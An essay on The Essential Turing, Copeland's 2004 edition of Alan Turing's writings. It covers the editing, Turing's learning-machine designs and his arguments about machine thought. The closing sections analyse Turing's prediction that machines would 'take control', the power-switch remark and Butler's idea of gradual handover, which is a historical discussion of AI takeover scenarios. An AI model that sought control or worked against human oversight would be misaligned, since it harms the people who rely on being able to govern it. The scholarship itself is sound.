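# The Essential Turing (2004): Alan Turing's writings on thinking machines, edited by B. Jack Copeland

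## What is The Essential Turing, and what did its editor add?

*The Essential Turing* (2004) is a 613-page annotated collection of papers, letters and broadcasts by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The philosopher B. Jack Copeland edited it for Oxford University Press. The subjects range from mathematical logic and wartime codebreaking to the growth of plants and animals. About a quarter of the pages deal with whether a machine could think.

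Turing was born in London in 1912 and read mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, which made him a fellow at 22. In 1936 he published "On Computable Numbers", his most important theoretical paper. From September 1939 he worked at Bletchley Park, the headquarters of British codebreaking, where he broke the German navy's Enigma cipher and was the main designer of the bombe, a machine that searched through possible Enigma settings. The National Physical Laboratory in London recruited him in 1945 to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE. Manchester University had a computer working first, in June 1948, and later that year Turing moved there as deputy director of the computing laboratory, which had no director. In 1952 the authorities prosecuted him for homosexual activity, then a crime in Britain, and the court imposed twelve months of hormone treatment. He died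 on 7 June 1954, aged 41. The inquest ruled his death a suicide, though Copeland's biographical sketch gives no cause.

### The universal machine

Turing's later writing about thinking machines rests on a device he imagined in the 1936 paper, with a scanner and an endless tape of squares. The scanner examines one square at a time. It can print a symbol there, erase one, or move one square left or right. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of instructions specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. One of Turing's first examples starts on a blank tape and has four states, which Copeland letters a to d. The machine prints 0 in state a, 1 in state c, and nothing in b or d. Each time, it then moves one square right and goes into the next state, returning to a after d. It therefore prints 0 1 0 1 for ever, with a blank square after each digit.

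That machine performs only one task. Turing then noticed that a table of instructions is itself a string of symbols that can be written on a tape. He described a single machine, the universal machine, that reads another machine's table off its tape and carries it out line by line. Changing the table changes what the machine does. This is the principle of the stored programme (the book keeps the British spelling). The earliest electronic computers did not work this way. Operators used plugs and switches to set up the British Colossus of 1943 and the American ENIAC of 1945 for each new task. A modern digital computer is a universal machine in practical form, except that its memory is finite.

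### What the book contains

The seventeen chapters fall into four groups: logic, Enigma, artificial intelligence, and "artificial life", Copeland's heading for Turing's work on how patterns form in living things. Turing wrote all but one of the chapters, a history of naval codebreaking at Bletchley by Patrick Mahon. Two late pieces, on chess and on unsolvable problems, come at the end, and the mathematician John Dawson (2007), who reviewed the book for *The Review of Modern Logic*, could not see why they were not with the papers on artificial intelligence. The likely reason is that the texts run in order of date from chapter 9 onwards.

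Seven of the chapters bear on machine intelligence.

| Chapter | Text | Audience | First printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | "Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine", February 1947 | London Mathematical Society | 1986 |
| 10 | "Intelligent Machinery", 1948 | National Physical Laboratory (a technical report) | late 1960s |
| 11 | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", October 1950 | Readers of the philosophy journal *Mind* | 1950 |
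| 12 | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", c.1951 | The '51 Society, Manchester | 1959, with errors |
| 13 | "Can Digital Computers Think?", 15 May 1951 | Listeners to the BBC Third Programme | 1999 |
| 14 | "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", 14 January 1952 (a discussion among four speakers) | Listeners to the BBC Third Programme | 1999 |
| 16 | "Chess", 1953 | General readers of a book on computers | 1953 |

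Only two of the seven, the chess essay and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), appeared in print during Turing's lifetime. The 1950 paper introduced the imitation game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a human. For decades, readers had little else to tell them what Turing thought about machines. Copeland first published the two Third Programme texts in *Machine Intelligence 15* in 1999, and the 2004 book brought them to a much wider readership.

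The Third Programme was the BBC's highbrow network. Allan Jones, a historian at the Open University, estimates in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004) that one of its broadcasts in 1949 had around 90,000 listeners. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the BBC producer Archibald Clow met Turing in Manchester in 1950, while looking for new talent, and came away unimpressed. No sound recording of the May 1951 talk survives, but two texts do: a transcript that BBC staff typed from the disc, and Turing's own script, now at King's College. Copeland prints the script with Turing's handwritten corrections, so chapter 13 may differ in places from what Turing said on air.

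### The editor's additions

Copeland wrote long essays to introduce the main groups of chapters and shorter introductions to individual chapters. The introductions to the talks of about 1951 end with a note headed "Provenance", which identifies the typescript and its location. He also added footnotes, marked as the editor's, about particular words. In the 1950 paper as printed on page 463, for example, Turing predicts that a machine brought up by teaching will have "human fallibility" *omitted* in a natural way, without special coaching. The surrounding argument requires the opposite, and Copeland suggests in a note that the word is a printing error in *Mind*.

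The introductions also contain evidence that Copeland gathered himself, from letters and from interviews with people who had known Turing. Donald Michie, a Bletchley codebreaker who later founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, told him that Turing had circulated a typewritten paper on machine intelligence among his colleagues during the war. Copeland calls it "undoubtedly the earliest paper in the field of AI" (p. 353). "Undoubtedly" is a strong word here, because the paper is lost and Copeland knew of it through interviews half a century later.

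Other finds are better supported. Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow, heard Turing's talk of 15 May 1951 and wrote to him the same evening about how a machine might learn from a teacher. Copeland prints a long extract from the letter on page 358. By the summer of 1952 Strachey had a programme playing complete games of draughts on the Manchester computer. Copeland uses cases like this to argue that histories of artificial intelligence are wrong to begin, as they usually do, with a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which made the name "artificial intelligence" known, because such programmes were already running in Britain in 1951 and 1952. He supports this with dates and correspondence, and his case looks sound, at least on the programmes.

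### A phrase put back

"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" is the clearest example of what the editing does to a text. The talk takes up four pages in the book and had already been published twice. Turing's mother, Sara, included it in her 1959 biography of him, with what Copeland calls "some errors", and the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996.

Near the end, Turing says that intellectuals who fear losing their jobs to thinking machines are probably mistaken, because they would have plenty left to do. In Copeland's text, Turing's first example is "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say" (p. 475). The 1996 printing lacks those words, as do the typed lines of Copeland's source, a copy marked "Typist's Typescript". Someone added them to that copy by hand, with a note in the margin that they came from Turing's own typescript. Presumably the typist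 skipped them and a reader who had the original put them back. This evidence is second-hand, but it is hard to see why anyone would have invented it.

The phrase changes the sense of the passage. Without it, the intellectuals only have to keep their wits up to the machines' standard, which sounds like ordinary competition. In the fuller wording, their work is to figure out what the machines mean, and Turing uses "i.e." to present keeping up as another description of that work. The machines have already become hard to follow, and two sentences later he expects them to take control. Scholars have since adopted the fuller wording. Bernardo Gonçalves, for example, quoted it from the 2004 book in a 2023 article on Turing's hopes for intelligent machines.

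### When Turing gave the talk, and to whom

The date of that talk is uncertain, hence "c.1951". Copeland presents it as a contribution to *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme in which a guest spoke and a panel responded, produced by the BBC's Home Service at its Manchester studio. The programme was named after the year it first aired and ran for several years, so the talk could not have been given before 1951 but may have been given later.

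Copeland cites a June 2001 interview for this account. He spoke with Peter Hilton, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley and sat regularly on the panel. Hilton was well placed to know, but he was recalling events from about fifty years earlier. The interview seems to have changed Copeland's mind, because his 1999 edition of the three texts was titled "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts", while in the 2004 book he counts three radio broadcasts (p. 356).

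Other records confirm some of this. The catalogue of Turing's papers at King's College lists the piece as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester, from about 1951, so Hilton is not the only source for the link with the society. But the entry has nothing about radio. Jones's *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016) lists BBC programmes on computers and brains from 1946 to 1956 whose texts survive. It includes Turing twice, for May 1951 and January 1952, but no *'51 Society* talk. Jones presents the list as selective, though it includes a regional broadcast from the West of England, so a Manchester programme would have fitted. The BBC's online index of old listings has billings for the May 1951 talk and for the repeat of the January 1952 discussion, but no billing for Turing on *The '51 Society* has been found.

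In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her biography of Alan Turing, Sara Turing calls the talk of 15 May 1951 her son's first broadcast. If she was right, the Heretical Theory was broadcast later or not at all. But she is not wholly reliable on the broadcasts. She places the May talk second in its series, and Copeland follows her on page 476, but it was third. Jones gives the order as Douglas Hartree, Max Newman, then Turing, and Turing refers in the talk to what Hartree had already said. Sara Turing probably miscounted because she left Hartree out of her list of speakers.

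Hilton's account is probably correct, because he took part in the programme, he is specific, and none of the other records contradicts him. Copeland should still have hedged "three radio broadcasts" more, because the size of Turing's audience depends on whether the talk was broadcast. In 1949 the Home Service had about 39 per cent of the BBC's radio audience and the Third Programme had 1 per cent. Turing's remark about machines taking control may have reached more people than anything else he said on the subject if the talk was broadcast, but only a roomful of people in Manchester if it wasn't.

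### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers mostly welcomed the book. Jerry Lodder (2005), writing for the Mathematical Association of America, gave a friendly summary and noted that an explanation of the science and its later impact precedes each source. Dawson thought the selections "very well chosen" and the commentaries engrossing. He also explained why this single paperback, priced at £14.99, was needed when a *Collected Works of A. M. Turing* already existed. The four volumes of the *Collected Works*, three from 1992 and one from 2001, have different titles and editors, and many library catalogues do not list them as a set. He also found their editing uneven.

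The main critic was Andrew Hodges, whose 1983 biography, *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, is among those Copeland recommends. In his 2006 review for *The British Journal for the History of Science*, Hodges granted that Copeland was energetic, clear and detailed when pursuing a favoured thesis, but objected that other subjects went undiscussed. He also complained that the book has no list of Turing's works, so readers cannot judge how complete the selection is. A careless reader, he said, could miss that the *Collected Works* exists, since Copeland mentions it only in small print on pages 409, 510 and 581.

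Hodges is right that the list is missing. The contents go straight from chapter 17 to the index, and Dawson, who liked the book far more, also remarked on the lack of a bibliography. Hodges is also right about the *Collected Works*, at least in the places where a newcomer would look. It is absent from the acknowledgements, the list of biographies on page 3 and the further reading on artificial intelligence on page 361. This is awkward because Copeland says on page 2 that his book brings together for the first time the five papers Turing devoted exclusively to artificial intelligence (chapters 10 to 13 and 16), and a reader who has never heard of the earlier *Collected Works* cannot check this. The claim is true, since Jones noticed that the script of "Can Digital Computers Think?" is, "curiously", not in the *Collected Works*.

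The charge of neglected subjects is harder to settle. Hodges's example was Turing's wartime statistics, a method of weighing evidence that Hodges considered Turing's principal contribution to scientific codebreaking. The *Collected Works* represents it with papers by Turing's collaborator I. J. Good. But Dawson weakens this example by singling out the book's detailed explanation of Banburismus, Turing's statistical procedure against Enigma, as something the *Collected Works* does not provide. A better example of neglect is the introduction to the Heretical Theory. Copeland spends about half of its seven pages on the Mathematical Objection, the argument that theorems of logic set limits on machines that don't apply to human minds, and only one paragraph on machines taking control. He also refers readers to his own article on the Mathematical Objection.

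## How did Turing think a machine could come to think?

Turing argued that a digital computer could in principle behave like a brain, and he thought people would get it to do so mainly by teaching it. He made the first argument most plainly in his May 1951 radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?" He discussed teaching throughout his writings on thinking machines from 1947 to 1952, and he proposed several designs for machines that could learn.

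### From calculating machines to brains

The 1951 talk starts from the fact that a digital computer is a universal machine, able to do the work of any other calculating machine. By a calculating machine Turing meant one that takes in data and later prints out results, which excludes bulldozers and telescopes. To replace such a machine with a computer, a programmer writes a programme that works out what the machine would print in given circumstances, and the computer prints the same thing. So if any calculating machine can properly be called a brain, a digital computer with the right programme can be too. Turing then added the premise that real brains are machines of a sort. If they are, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

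Turing told his listeners that they could reasonably challenge some of this. The argument assumes that the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such predictions. It also requires a computer with enough speed and storage. Turing thought existing computers might well be fast enough, but that imitating a brain would probably take at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine. In January 1952 he put that machine's storage at half a million binary digits (zeros and ones), so a hundredfold increase would give 50 million. In 1950 he had named a thousand million, twenty times as many, for the imitation game alone. Either he had become more optimistic or he meant far more than the hundredfold minimum.

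In the 1950 paper, Turing in effect answers Eddington, although he was addressing a different worry, that nerves vary continuously and computers move in steps. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, so its answers are slightly uncertain. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer for π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and less for the others, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. If chance plays a part in the brain, a computer could copy the odds without predicting each event. This is a good reply provided that somebody can find out the odds.

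At a Manchester seminar in October 1949, the philosopher Michael Polanyi challenged the premise that brains are machines, saying that people can fully specify a machine but not a mind. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the surviving notes of that discussion, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could discover the programme inside even quite a simple machine by watching it, so failure to find the brain's programme proves nothing. His reply defends the premise against Polanyi but gives no positive reason to believe it.

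Even if every assumption holds, the argument shows only that a suitable programme exists. Turing compared writing that programme to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

### Why an intelligent machine must make mistakes

The Mathematical Objection starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Turing's 1936 results imply a similar limit for machines. Any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will answer some question about machines wrongly or never answer it. According to the objection, human mathematicians escape such limits because they can always look for a new method.

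Turing's short answer in 1950 was that nobody had proved that people escape these limits. He thought the objection deserved a fuller answer, and his main one goes back to his London lecture of February 1947. The theorems apply to machines that never give a wrong answer, and nobody asks this of a mathematician. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (p. 394). In 1948 he illustrated the point with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. A teacher asked the young Gauss to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and he wrote down 483 at once, presumably because he saw that the terms rise by equal steps and used a short cut. Turing then imagined a similar sum in which one term slightly breaks the pattern. Gauss might miss this and get the answer wrong, while duller children, adding term by term, would get it right.

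Turing expected a learning machine to make mistakes in the same way and to recover from them. At the 1949 seminar he described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, goes back to look for its cause. When Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, asked whether human beings do this, Turing answered, "Yes – mathematicians".

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, revived the objection and replied to Turing by name. Turing had said that a person who catches out one machine has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine, since there may be cleverer ones. Lucas answered that one triumph is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to say which machine, and whichever one they choose will have a formula that it cannot prove and that a person can see to be true. Adding the formula to the machine's axioms only produces another machine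 with another such formula. Max Newman, the Manchester professor of mathematics, had pointed out in 1949 that a machine could produce these formulae by rule, but Lucas held that a machine with that rule built in has a further formula of its own. He also thought that a random element does not help, because nobody can outwit a machine to the extent that it acts at random, but its performance won't look intelligent.

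According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with all of a human being's cognitive abilities, even in principle. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has defended a version of the argument since 1989. He holds that no set of computational rules can capture human insight.

In his introduction to the Heretical Theory, Copeland suggests that Turing's ultimate answer to the mathematical objection was learning. When a tutor corrects an error by supplying a better method, the machine's table of instructions changes, and it in effect becomes a different machine that can prove more. In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland calls this Turing's "multi-machine picture of mathematics". He also argues that the objection proves too much. If it were sound, it would also rule out a very broad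 range of imaginary machines more powerful than any computer, and it is hard to see what scientific account of the mind would be left. Penrose accepts that the argument applies well beyond computers.

The point about learning works only if the new methods come from outside. A machine that rewrites its own instructions by a fixed rule is still a single machine, and Lucas can look for its unprovable formula. Turing knew this, and remarked in 1950 that the basic rules of a learning machine never change. The appeal to mistakes is stronger, because Lucas needs the machine to be consistent and a person to know that it is, yet he admits that there is no absolute proof of this. Gödel concluded more cautiously that either no machine can match the mind or there are mathematical questions that nobody can ever settle. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, proved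 this statement in a formal system suited to Penrose's most sophisticated argument. The statement is compatible with Turing's view, because the second alternative may be the true one.

### Orders with unforeseen results

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything". She added that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951. Mathematicians planned the whole calculation in advance and preferred to have as little doubt as possible about what would happen.

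But Turing denied that Lovelace's dictum set a limit on how people could use computers. Readers tend to add the word "only" to it. Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people do order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he said people need not know what their orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. He had set up a small programme on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried.

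Originality requires more than unpredictability, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. In the 1951 talk, Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its programme led it to do something *interesting* that nobody had anticipated. In 1948 he had compared the case to that of a teacher who is pleased by a pupil's discoveries but does not claim them as his own. The comparison is fair only if machines can learn roughly as pupils do, so his answer to Lovelace depends on his ideas about teaching.

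### Sixty programmers or one child

Turing's main practical reason for teaching a machine rather than programming it entirely by hand was the amount of work. In 1950 he estimated that a machine would need no more than about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play the imitation game well, half his estimate for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about 1,000 digits of programme a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or just over 10<sup>9</sup>, and could finish by the end of the century if they never had to throw anything away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

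Turing proposed to write a programme for the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so that the programme would be fairly short. This assumption is the weakest part of the plan. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another design and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

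### The machines of 1948

In his 1948 report, Turing had already designed, on paper, some machines that could be taught. The simplest, which he called A-type unorganised machines, consist of identical units wired together at random. Each unit takes signals from two others and outputs 0 if both were 1 a moment earlier, and 1 otherwise. Turing thought this was about the simplest possible model of a nervous system. His B-type machines have a switch on every connection, so that a trainer can block some of them. He suggested that a newborn's cortex is also an unorganised machine, and that upbringing organises it.

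The P-type machine is the one Turing trained. It has a numbered list of situations, and in each one it performs an action and then moves to one of two possible next situations. For some situations, a memory switch or an outside signal determines the move. For the rest, the entry in the machine's table starts blank, and training fills it in.

1. On reaching a blank entry, the machine picks one of the two moves at random and enters it tentatively. Turing suggested using pencil.
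2. Whenever it returns to that situation, it makes the same move again.
3. A pleasure signal makes all the tentative entries permanent, and they go into ink.
4. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, so the machine has to choose afresh.

Turing's small example has five situations. The machine happened to go from situation 3 to situation 1 and back, then kept repeating both moves, alternating actions B and A. A pain signal broke the loop, and on its next visit to situation 1 the machine went to situation 2 instead. Under these rules, a pleasure signal during the loop would have made it permanent, because pain cancels only tentative entries. The signals are also crude, since punishing one bad choice cancels any good choices made since the last reward.

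Turing then gave a larger P-type machine an external memory and turned it into a universal machine. He applied pain continuously and watched thousands of moves until he had worked out the machine's table. He decided what each blank entry should be, and only then used pain and pleasure to fill the entries in. This was hardly like teaching a child, and he called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing".

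In 1950 Turing wrote that he had taught a child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland thinks he probably meant the same experiment. The remark about method fits, although "a few things" would understate the result, a universal machine. In the BBC discussion of January 1952 Turing said that a machine he had tried to teach learned very slowly and needed a great deal of intervention. When Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine had been learning, Turing replied, "I suppose we both were".

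### A schoolmaster and two keys

The Heretical Theory talk of about 1951 includes a safeguard against this kind of teaching. The teacher should be a competent schoolmaster who knows no details of the machine's inner workings. A mechanic may keep it running, and return it to an earlier state if he suspects a fault, but must take no part in the lessons. Otherwise someone could arrange the machine's experiences to build up a structure planned beforehand, which Turing thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside.

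This machine keeps a chronological list of everything it has said, everything said to it, and every move it has made in games. It searches the list using "indexes of experiences". One might be an alphabetical index of words with the times they were used, and another a collection of patterns from the board game Go. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of its present situation, finds what it did in similar cases and how well that turned out, and chooses accordingly. If past cases disagree, it might at first follow the majority. Later it could use its indexes to work out a better rule for itself.

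The machine has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, which the schoolmaster presses to teach it which outcomes are good or bad. In time it would treat other things as good or bad because they had regularly occurred with either key. For example, signs of anger from the schoolmaster might become so ominous that he no longer needed to "apply the cane".

### Where chance helps

Turing also wanted each machine to have a random element, in this case a tape of random 0s and 1s that it would use to make choices. An experimenter could then fake some of the choices to steer the machine's development. Ten choices between 0 and 1 can go 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways, so if the experimenter dictates all ten, about one in 1,024 machines left to chance will make the same choices and should develop as far. To get the same result by luck, he would have to bring up about a thousand machines.

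In the 1950 paper Turing recommended searching at random, but in his example counting in order is usually faster. He imagined looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only one is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while drawing at random from the 149 candidates, without keeping track of earlier draws, takes 149 tries on average.

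Random search does better than systematic search when there are many solutions and they lie far from the starting point. If every number from 150 to 199 were a solution, counting up would take 100 tries and drawing at random about three. Turing thought learning was similar, because a great many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher, and a systematic search might have to go through an enormous block of failures before finding one.

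### What rewards cannot carry

Turing did not think a machine could be taught by rewards and punishments alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. A teacher who gave one signal a second, day and night, would need nearly 32 years to convey 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits.

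Turing therefore wanted separate "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey these orders, and after that it would need far fewer rewards and punishments. One version of the child machine has rules of logic built in. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and starts its homework.

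A teacher of this kind lacks the programmer's clear picture of what the machine is doing at each moment. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He considered this an important feature of learning machines and used it as further evidence against Lovelace's dictum.

### Would it need appetites?

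In the 1952 discussion, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite thought a machine would also need "something corresponding to a set of appetites" to learn from experience in general. People learn from almost any feature of their surroundings, he said, because they attend to what interests them, and their interests come from appetites, drives and instincts. The machine might need emotions too, to activate other parts of it when its surroundings became too threatening. Even a tantrum can help a person escape responsibility.

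Turing answered that he did not envisage teaching a machine "to throw temperamental scenes". He expected something similar to appear anyway as a by-product of genuine teaching, and thought the teachers would be more interested in curbing it than in encouraging it. The machine's displays would differ from human ones but be recognisable as variations on them. He did not reply to the point about attention. The two keys give the machine something like an appetite, since they make some outcomes better for it than others, but the schoolmaster decides when to press them.

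### Teaching machines now

Companies train today's language models in two main stages that partly resemble Turing's scheme. In pretraining, a network that starts with random settings adjusts billions of numbers as it learns to predict the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, rewards then make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Zero (January 2025) by rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers and for following a required format. Turing would have recognised the rewards and the developers' limited knowledge of what goes on inside the model. But he meant pleasure and pain to teach a machine to obey orders given in a language, whereas a language model learns language first, from far more text than any child could read and without a schoolmaster talking to it. The training procedure also calculates how to change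 each number, while a P-type machine can only choose again at random. And developers usually fix the numbers before the public uses the model, so it does not keep learning from its conversations as Turing's child machine would.

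## What did Turing mean by machines taking control?

Turing thought that if machines could think, they would become more intelligent than people and at some point take control. He used the phrase "take control" in the last sentence of his Heretical Theory talk but never described what that would be like. He explained it only by referring to *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler's satirical novel, in which a scholar argues that people are becoming the servants of their machines. In his BBC talk of May 1951, Turing spoke of danger and humiliation but did not say that machines would take control. People who quote him often confuse the two talks.

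### The two passages

The Heretical Theory passage is one paragraph at the end of the talk (p. 475). Turing asked his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that thinking machines were a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences of building them. He expected great opposition, partly from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his audience to *Erewhon* for how this would happen.

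"Should" here is the older British form of "would". Turing was telling his audience what they would have to expect if his assumption held, and he did not doubt the assumption. Earlier in the talk he had said it was his "contention" that people could construct machines that simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely (p. 472).

In the BBC passage (pp. 485–486), Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He noted that pigs or rats could in theory overtake people too, but nobody worries about that because it would take several million years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within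 the next millennium". He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Turing mentioned the power switch only to say that people would feel humbled even if it worked. He gave no opinion on whether it would work. So the two talks are compatible, because people might keep control for a while and still lose it in the end.

Turing's remarks on timing are harder to reconcile. In the BBC talk he thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably pass for a person in typed conversation. If machines then soon outstripped people, as he said in the other talk, the danger was decades away, but "remote" suggests centuries. Perhaps he meant the millennium as an outer limit, to contrast with the millions of years that the pigs and rats would need.

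### Masters, servants and gibberish

Turing had described machines taking over people's work four years earlier, in his London lecture of February 1947 (p. 392). He divided the future staff of the ACE, the computer he was designing, into masters and servants. The masters would write its programmes, and the servants would feed it cards, repair it and collect data. In time, Turing said, the computer would "take over the functions both of masters and of servants". Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters could be replaced too, because somebody can write a programme for any technique as soon as it becomes routine.

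He added that the masters might refuse to let this happen. They would then "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anybody made dangerous suggestions, presumably that a machine could do their jobs. He thought such a reaction "a very real danger". Between 1947 and 1951, the danger he had in mind changed from experts holding the machines back to the machines outthinking everyone.

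### A missing premise

The argument of the Heretical Theory talk has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Thinking machines are possible.
2. Once they exist, they will soon become more intelligent than people.
3. They will not die, and they can improve one another by conversation.
4. Therefore people would at some stage have to expect the machines to take control.

The third premise helps explain how the machines could keep improving. Death ends a person's learning, but Turing said in the same talk that a mechanic could return a machine to an earlier state, so a breakdown need not destroy what it had learned.

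None of this explains why more intelligence should bring control. A brilliant adviser has no control if everyone ignores the advice, and the most intelligent people rarely run countries. Turing didn't say what the machines would want. His conclusion requires a further premise, either that the machines would seek control or that people would give it to them.

The machine Turing designed in that talk offers little support for the idea that machines would seek control. It learns from how its past choices turned out. If somebody switched it off for good, it could not record the outcome, so it could not learn from experience to avoid being switched off. Late in its education, when Turing expected it to devise better rules for itself, it might work out by reasoning that it should avoid this, but he did not raise the possibility.

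### What Butler supplies

Butler was a young Englishman living in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *The Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that people were creating their own successors and would end up in the position that horses and dogs occupy now (Taylor and Dorin, 2018, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*). His argument does not require machines to want anything. Two years later he tried out a friendlier idea, that machines are extensions of the human body.

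Butler developed these thoughts furthest in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of *Erewhon*. The novel describes an imaginary country whose inhabitants destroyed most of their machinery after reading a treatise on where it was leading. Butler answered the objection that machines cannot breed by arguing that many living things need help to reproduce, as flowers need bees, and that people help machines in the same way. According to Taylor and Dorin, he thought market economics drove the process. People put enormous labour into making each generation of machines better than the last because they believe it is in their interest. In Butler's account, the machines exploit what he called man's "grovelling preference" for material over spiritual interests, and people might grow physically weaker as the machines improve.

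Gradual handover fills the gap in Turing's argument quite well. People hand a task to a machine whenever the machine does it better. Machines more intelligent than people would do nearly everything better, including planning and making decisions. Each handover would look sensible, and after enough of them people could no longer manage without the machines. Turing's 1947 lecture describes the same kind of process, in which the computer takes over one function after another because people write the programmes for it.

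Butler's argument also works for machines with no intelligence, since a country can depend on steam engines. But people depend on wheat without being governed by it, so dependence alone is not control. The intelligence in Turing's second premise matters because a society that depends on machines for its decisions has handed over much of its government. This is probably the best reading of "take control", since Turing himself explains the phrase by adding "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon*. His explanation is short, however, and he may only have wanted a title his audience would recognise.

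### Was he joking?

Copeland, Turing's editor, did not take the prediction very seriously. He calls it "now hackneyed" and writes, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff" (p. 470). He adds that the images nevertheless show Turing's profound grasp of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny and had managed only straightforward tasks. He is right that the idea is familiar, and it already was in 1951. Taylor and Dorin describe a 1929 magazine story, S. Fowler Wright's *Automata*, in which machines no longer need people and design their own offspring. Turing's contribution was to connect the idea with a kind of machine that already existed. But a hackneyed prediction can still be correct, and Copeland gives no argument against this one. He also says that there is "more of the same" in the BBC talk, which is a loose description because the machines in that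 passage never take over.

In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) argues that Turing was poking fun at public fears of the new "electronic brains". She describes his attitude as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge", and thinks he almost welcomed the prospect of a humiliating lesson for the human race. The pigs and rats are funny, but Turing also uses them to concede that people reasonably ignore some threats to their position, and then to explain why the threat from machines is different.

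Some of Proudfoot's evidence is weaker than it looks. She uses the words "And then, he said" to link a quotation from the BBC talk on the next millennium to the line about taking control, which comes from the other talk. She notes that Turing used the word "superseded", as the physicist Stephen Hawking did in his 2014 warning about AI, but Turing was talking about the pig or the rat superseding humans. She also treats *Erewhon* as ridicule of people who opposed machinery, while Taylor and Dorin think Butler had come to fear the effect of machines on people. If Butler was partly in earnest, Turing's reference to him does not show that Turing was joking.

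Turing presented the BBC passage under the heading of "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, which is a better reason to take it lightly but does not show that he dismissed the danger. He considered it irrational to conclude that machines cannot think because one dislikes the idea that they might. He had rejected the same reasoning in 1948, when he listed people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, and in 1950 as the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences would be "too dreadful" and that people should therefore hope machines cannot think. Someone can reject this reasoning and still find the consequences dreadful. In 1951 Turing agreed that the idea had many unpleasant features, and he went on to describe several, including the danger.

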